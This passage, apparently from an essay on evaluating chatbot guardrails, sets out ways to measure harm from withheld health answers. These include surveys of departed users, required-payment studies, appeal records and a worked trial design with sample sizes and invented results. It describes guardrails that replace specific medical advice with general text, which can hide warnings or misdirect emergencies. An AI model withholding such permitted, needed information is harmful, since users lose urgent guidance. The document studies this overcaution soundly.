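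Some people will lower their rating just because they dislike having something withheld. To measure that effect, the company could withhold an unimportant sentence from another group, reveal it later and see how far their ratings fall. The company can't use this method when the withheld answer is dangerous, and it shouldn't delay revealing an urgent one. If a reviewer finds that a guardrail removed a warning about a drug interaction, the user needs to see the warning that day.

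### Finding the people who left

Users who left because of a guardrail will be missing from a follow-up survey unless researchers contact them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 returned. Of these, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use recorded as zero. A survey of current users would have excluded them.

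The other 743 people did not return, which could bias the results. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. This helps if the model of who returns is right, but nobody can check that against people who never answered. A company has better information than outside researchers because its logs show how the people who didn't return used the product until they stopped.

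Recruiting former users through online communities is less reliable. *Large Language Lovers* received 502 responses to its survey of people with AI companions and kept 43 after removing spam and low-quality answers. Some of the removed responses probably came from people who wanted the gift card offered to participants. A company can avoid this problem by inviting former users from its own list of accounts, provided they agreed beforehand to be contacted after leaving.

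Researchers also have to ask users why they left. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers had quit Character.AI because they found it too censored, and others because they had realised how much of their summer they had spent on it. The company's logs would show only a closed account in both cases.

### What people would have to be paid

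Asking users how much money they would need to give up a feature can distinguish those who would miss it slightly from those who depend on it, which a five-point scale can't do because it has a highest answer. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single amount, chosen at random for each person between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much compensation people would need.

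In March 2026, the median user would apparently have given up every chatbot for about $11, while 12% of users refused even $500. The average amount required was $124.50, though the true average could be higher because the calculation caps each user's amount at $500. A company that asked about a single feature might find a similar pattern. Most users might give up answers about medicines for a dollar or two, while a man who manages his father's nine prescriptions might want hundreds of dollars.

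Estimates of total benefit can mislead in the same way as average satisfaction. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the yearly benefit to American users at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $172 billion in March. The total rose only because more people were using AI, while the value per user fell slightly.

The question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they could really lose the tools. A company can make the offer real. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people to bid for a week's subscription to an AI assistant. Anyone who bid at least what the service cost to provide got access and paid only that cost, so people had no reason to bid more or less than the subscription was worth to them. To estimate the money value of what users lose to a guardrail, a company would reverse the procedure. Users would name the smallest payment they would accept to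 lose health answers for a month, and the company would draw a price at random. Anyone who had asked for that price or less would receive it and lose the feature.

The payment users would require to accept a restriction still depends on what they know. The woman who can't tell that her list of drug interactions is missing a fourth would not ask for much to give that one up. The payment also depends on income. Because $50 means more to someone who is short of money, adding up the payments would give poorer users' losses less weight. People who can get the same answer from another chatbot will ask for very little, which is a fair measure of their loss as long as the other chatbot stays unrestricted.

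### Appeals and medical records

Sometimes a record of harm already exists. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account to explain what it did, why, whether it used automated means and how to seek redress (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). The rule doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that withholds an answer, but a company could voluntarily offer the same explanation and an appeal button.

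Platforms' appeal figures are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined how five platforms reported their decisions and appeals. Pinterest filed about two statements of reasons for each monthly user, while YouTube filed about one for every nine monthly users. That could reflect different amounts of moderation or different ways of counting. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in one set of records and none in another.

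Even accurate appeal records leave out most of the people affected. Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, and a mother with a feverish child at two in the morning will look elsewhere instead of filling in a form. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the guardrail's error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Appeals are most useful for finding particular mistakes quickly.

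Records of adverse events, such as hospital admissions, measure harm more directly. Studies of such records found overdoses following opioid reductions that satisfaction scores did not show, but those studies used insurance records for tens of thousands of patients. If one affected request in 10,000 led to a hospital admission that the full answer would have prevented, a trial with 2,800 people behind the guardrail would most likely record no such admission. The company would also need users' permission to match their chatbot accounts to their medical records, and many would sensibly refuse.

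| Measure | Delay | Main cost | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Days | Experts' time | Strangers read users' conversations |
| Test without the tool | Hours to weeks | Supervised sessions | Low |
| Repeated ratings | Weeks | Payments to keep people answering | Users report on their health and relationships |
| Ratings after disclosure | Days | Preparing and checking the full answers | The company stores answers it meant to withhold |
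| Follow-up of leavers | Months | Tracing people and paying them | The company keeps details of people who left |
| Required payment | Minutes, or a month if real | Compensation, if real | Low |
| Appeals and medical records | Days to years | Reviewers and access to records | Someone links accounts to medical histories |

### A plan for a guardrail on health questions

Suppose a company adds a guardrail that replaces its chatbot's specific advice about symptoms and medicines with general information and a suggestion to see a doctor or pharmacist. The guardrail activates in 5% of sessions. Users might be worse off because they don't learn that a symptom is urgent, or better off because the chatbot no longer gives them wrong advice.

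The main outcome is whether the user reached a correct next step, measured on the same five-step scale that Bean and colleagues used. The company invites users to join the trial before any of them has encountered the guardrail, then randomly assigns those who agree to have the guardrail or not. Its classifier also runs silently in the group without the guardrail, so the company can compare only the requests that the guardrail affected or would have affected. Users in both groups still see emergency numbers when they describe an obvious emergency.

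Three days after a user's first affected request, the company asks her what she did about the problem, along with a short list of standard questions about her symptoms. The list is needed because people often leave things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Two clinicians then decide independently what she should have done, and a third settles disagreements. They see her question and her symptoms but not her name, the chatbot's answer or what she did, so they can't favour either group.

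The company expects 80% of users to take a correct step without the guardrail, and decides in advance that it will accept a loss of less than three percentage points. For a one-sided 2.5% test with an 80% chance of success if the guardrail truly makes no difference, the number of affected requests needed in each group is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03²,

or about 2,790. At a firing rate of 5%, that takes about 56,000 sessions per group. Counting only each person's first affected request raises the number somewhat. If everyone has six sessions during the trial and the guardrail is equally likely to fire in any of them, the company needs about 63,000.

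The 80% is a guess that a small pilot should check. If only 43% of users took the right step, as in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, each group would need about 4,280 affected requests. The three-point margin also needs to be justified, because it means accepting up to three more wrong decisions for every 100 people the guardrail affects. The company should agree on it with doctors and patients as well as its own product team.

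The clinicians' time is the largest expense. Reading 5,580 cases twice, at five minutes per reading, takes 930 hours, which would cost about $140,000 at $150 an hour. That is expensive for a survey, but a company with millions of users could easily afford it.

Missing answers are the greatest threat to the result. Suppose the company contacts enough people to get its 2,790 answers per group, 30% of those contacted never reply, and the two groups do equally well among those who do. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.1, which is inside the margin. But if the guardrail users who didn't reply did just over five points worse than the people in the other group who didn't reply, the loss across everyone could exceed the margin. The company should therefore telephone a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and pay them for their time, before it spends money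 on a larger trial.

### A separate limit for emergencies

An average can hide serious harm to the users with the most at stake, here those who needed to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. Chatbots are weak at directing people to emergency care even when they give advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

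If one affected request in ten is an emergency, the main trial will include only about 279 emergencies in each group. Assuming that 60% of these users would get the right help without the guardrail, the trial could reliably rule out only losses of about 12 percentage points or more. That margin is too wide for emergencies. A margin of five points requires about 1,510 emergencies per group, or roughly 300,000 sessions. To save money, once the trial has enough ordinary cases, the company can keep it running and have nurses pick out the likely emergencies, so that doctors read only those. The nurses must not know which group a user is in.

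The guardrail has to pass both tests. An independent doctor should also review the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial if people with the guardrail are clearly missing more emergencies than people without it.

### Leavers and the satisfaction question

After three months, the company counts how many people in each group have stopped using the chatbot. If 8% of the group without the guardrail have left (223 people) and 11% of the group with it (307 people), the guardrail probably caused about 84 people to leave. The company tries to reach all 530 and asks where they now take their health questions and whether they have put off seeing a doctor. It can't tell which of the 307 are the extra 84, but it can compare the two groups' answers. Three months is a compromise, because after three weeks the company would reach more of them but fewer would have had another health problem.

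Everyone in the trial also rates the answer from one to five straight after the session, and can say what annoyed them. The company uses these ratings to find faults that users are well placed to spot, such as a notice that sounds like an accusation or a suggestion to call a surgery that is closed, and not to decide whether the guardrail did harm. It can show half of the guardrail group a notice saying "I can't give medical advice" and the other half "I can't suggest a dose without your records, but a pharmacist can today." With about 1,395 people seeing each notice, it can expect to detect a difference of 0.11 points in their ratings.

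If a rating is puzzling, the company can ask the user about it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of warnings added to chatbots, asked people whether their trust rating had reflected the chatbot itself, their experience of using it with the warnings, or both. Similarly, a one-star satisfaction rating might reflect the user's opinion of the guardrail, her opinion of the chatbot, or a bad week.

### Reading three possible results

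The table shows invented results for the guardrail group minus the comparison group. The first two columns give differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The margins are three points for all affected users and five for emergencies.

| Result | Correct next step, all affected users | Correct next step, emergencies | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are annoyed but decide as well as before | +1.0 (−1.1 to +3.1) | −0.5 (−4.0 to +3.0) | −0.40 |
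| Users are content but decide worse | −6.0 (−8.2 to −3.8) | −5.0 (−8.5 to −1.5) | +0.10 |
| Users do well on average, but emergencies are unclear | −0.3 (−2.4 to +1.8) | −3.0 (−6.5 to +0.5) | 0.00 |

When users are annoyed but decide about as well as before, the guardrail passes both tests. The company can keep it and use the comments to improve the wording. It should not say that the guardrail had no downside, because users were annoyed and some probably spent an evening finding what the chatbot used to tell them. But if the company had relied on satisfaction, it might have removed the guardrail.

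Satisfaction and outcomes disagree more dangerously when users are content but make worse decisions. A man with chest pain, for example, might find calm, well-written general information reassuring enough to go to bed. Six more of every 100 affected users take a wrong step, which is 3,000 people per million sessions if each session has a different user. The company should rely on the outcomes rather than the survey, because the clinicians knew what these users needed and the users did not. It could narrow or withdraw the guardrail, or argue that it prevents some greater harm, but that argument would require evidence of the greater harm and an acknowledgment of the harm the guardrail does.

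In the remaining case, the guardrail passes the main test and satisfaction hasn't moved. The company still can't claim that the guardrail did no harm, because the trial hasn't ruled out a loss of more than five points among people who needed urgent care. The trial also hasn't shown that there is any loss. If the true loss is three points, the company would need about 9,500 emergencies in each group to have a good chance of showing that it is below five. It would do better to let the chatbot give specific advice whenever someone's symptoms could be an emergency, and then test the guardrail again.
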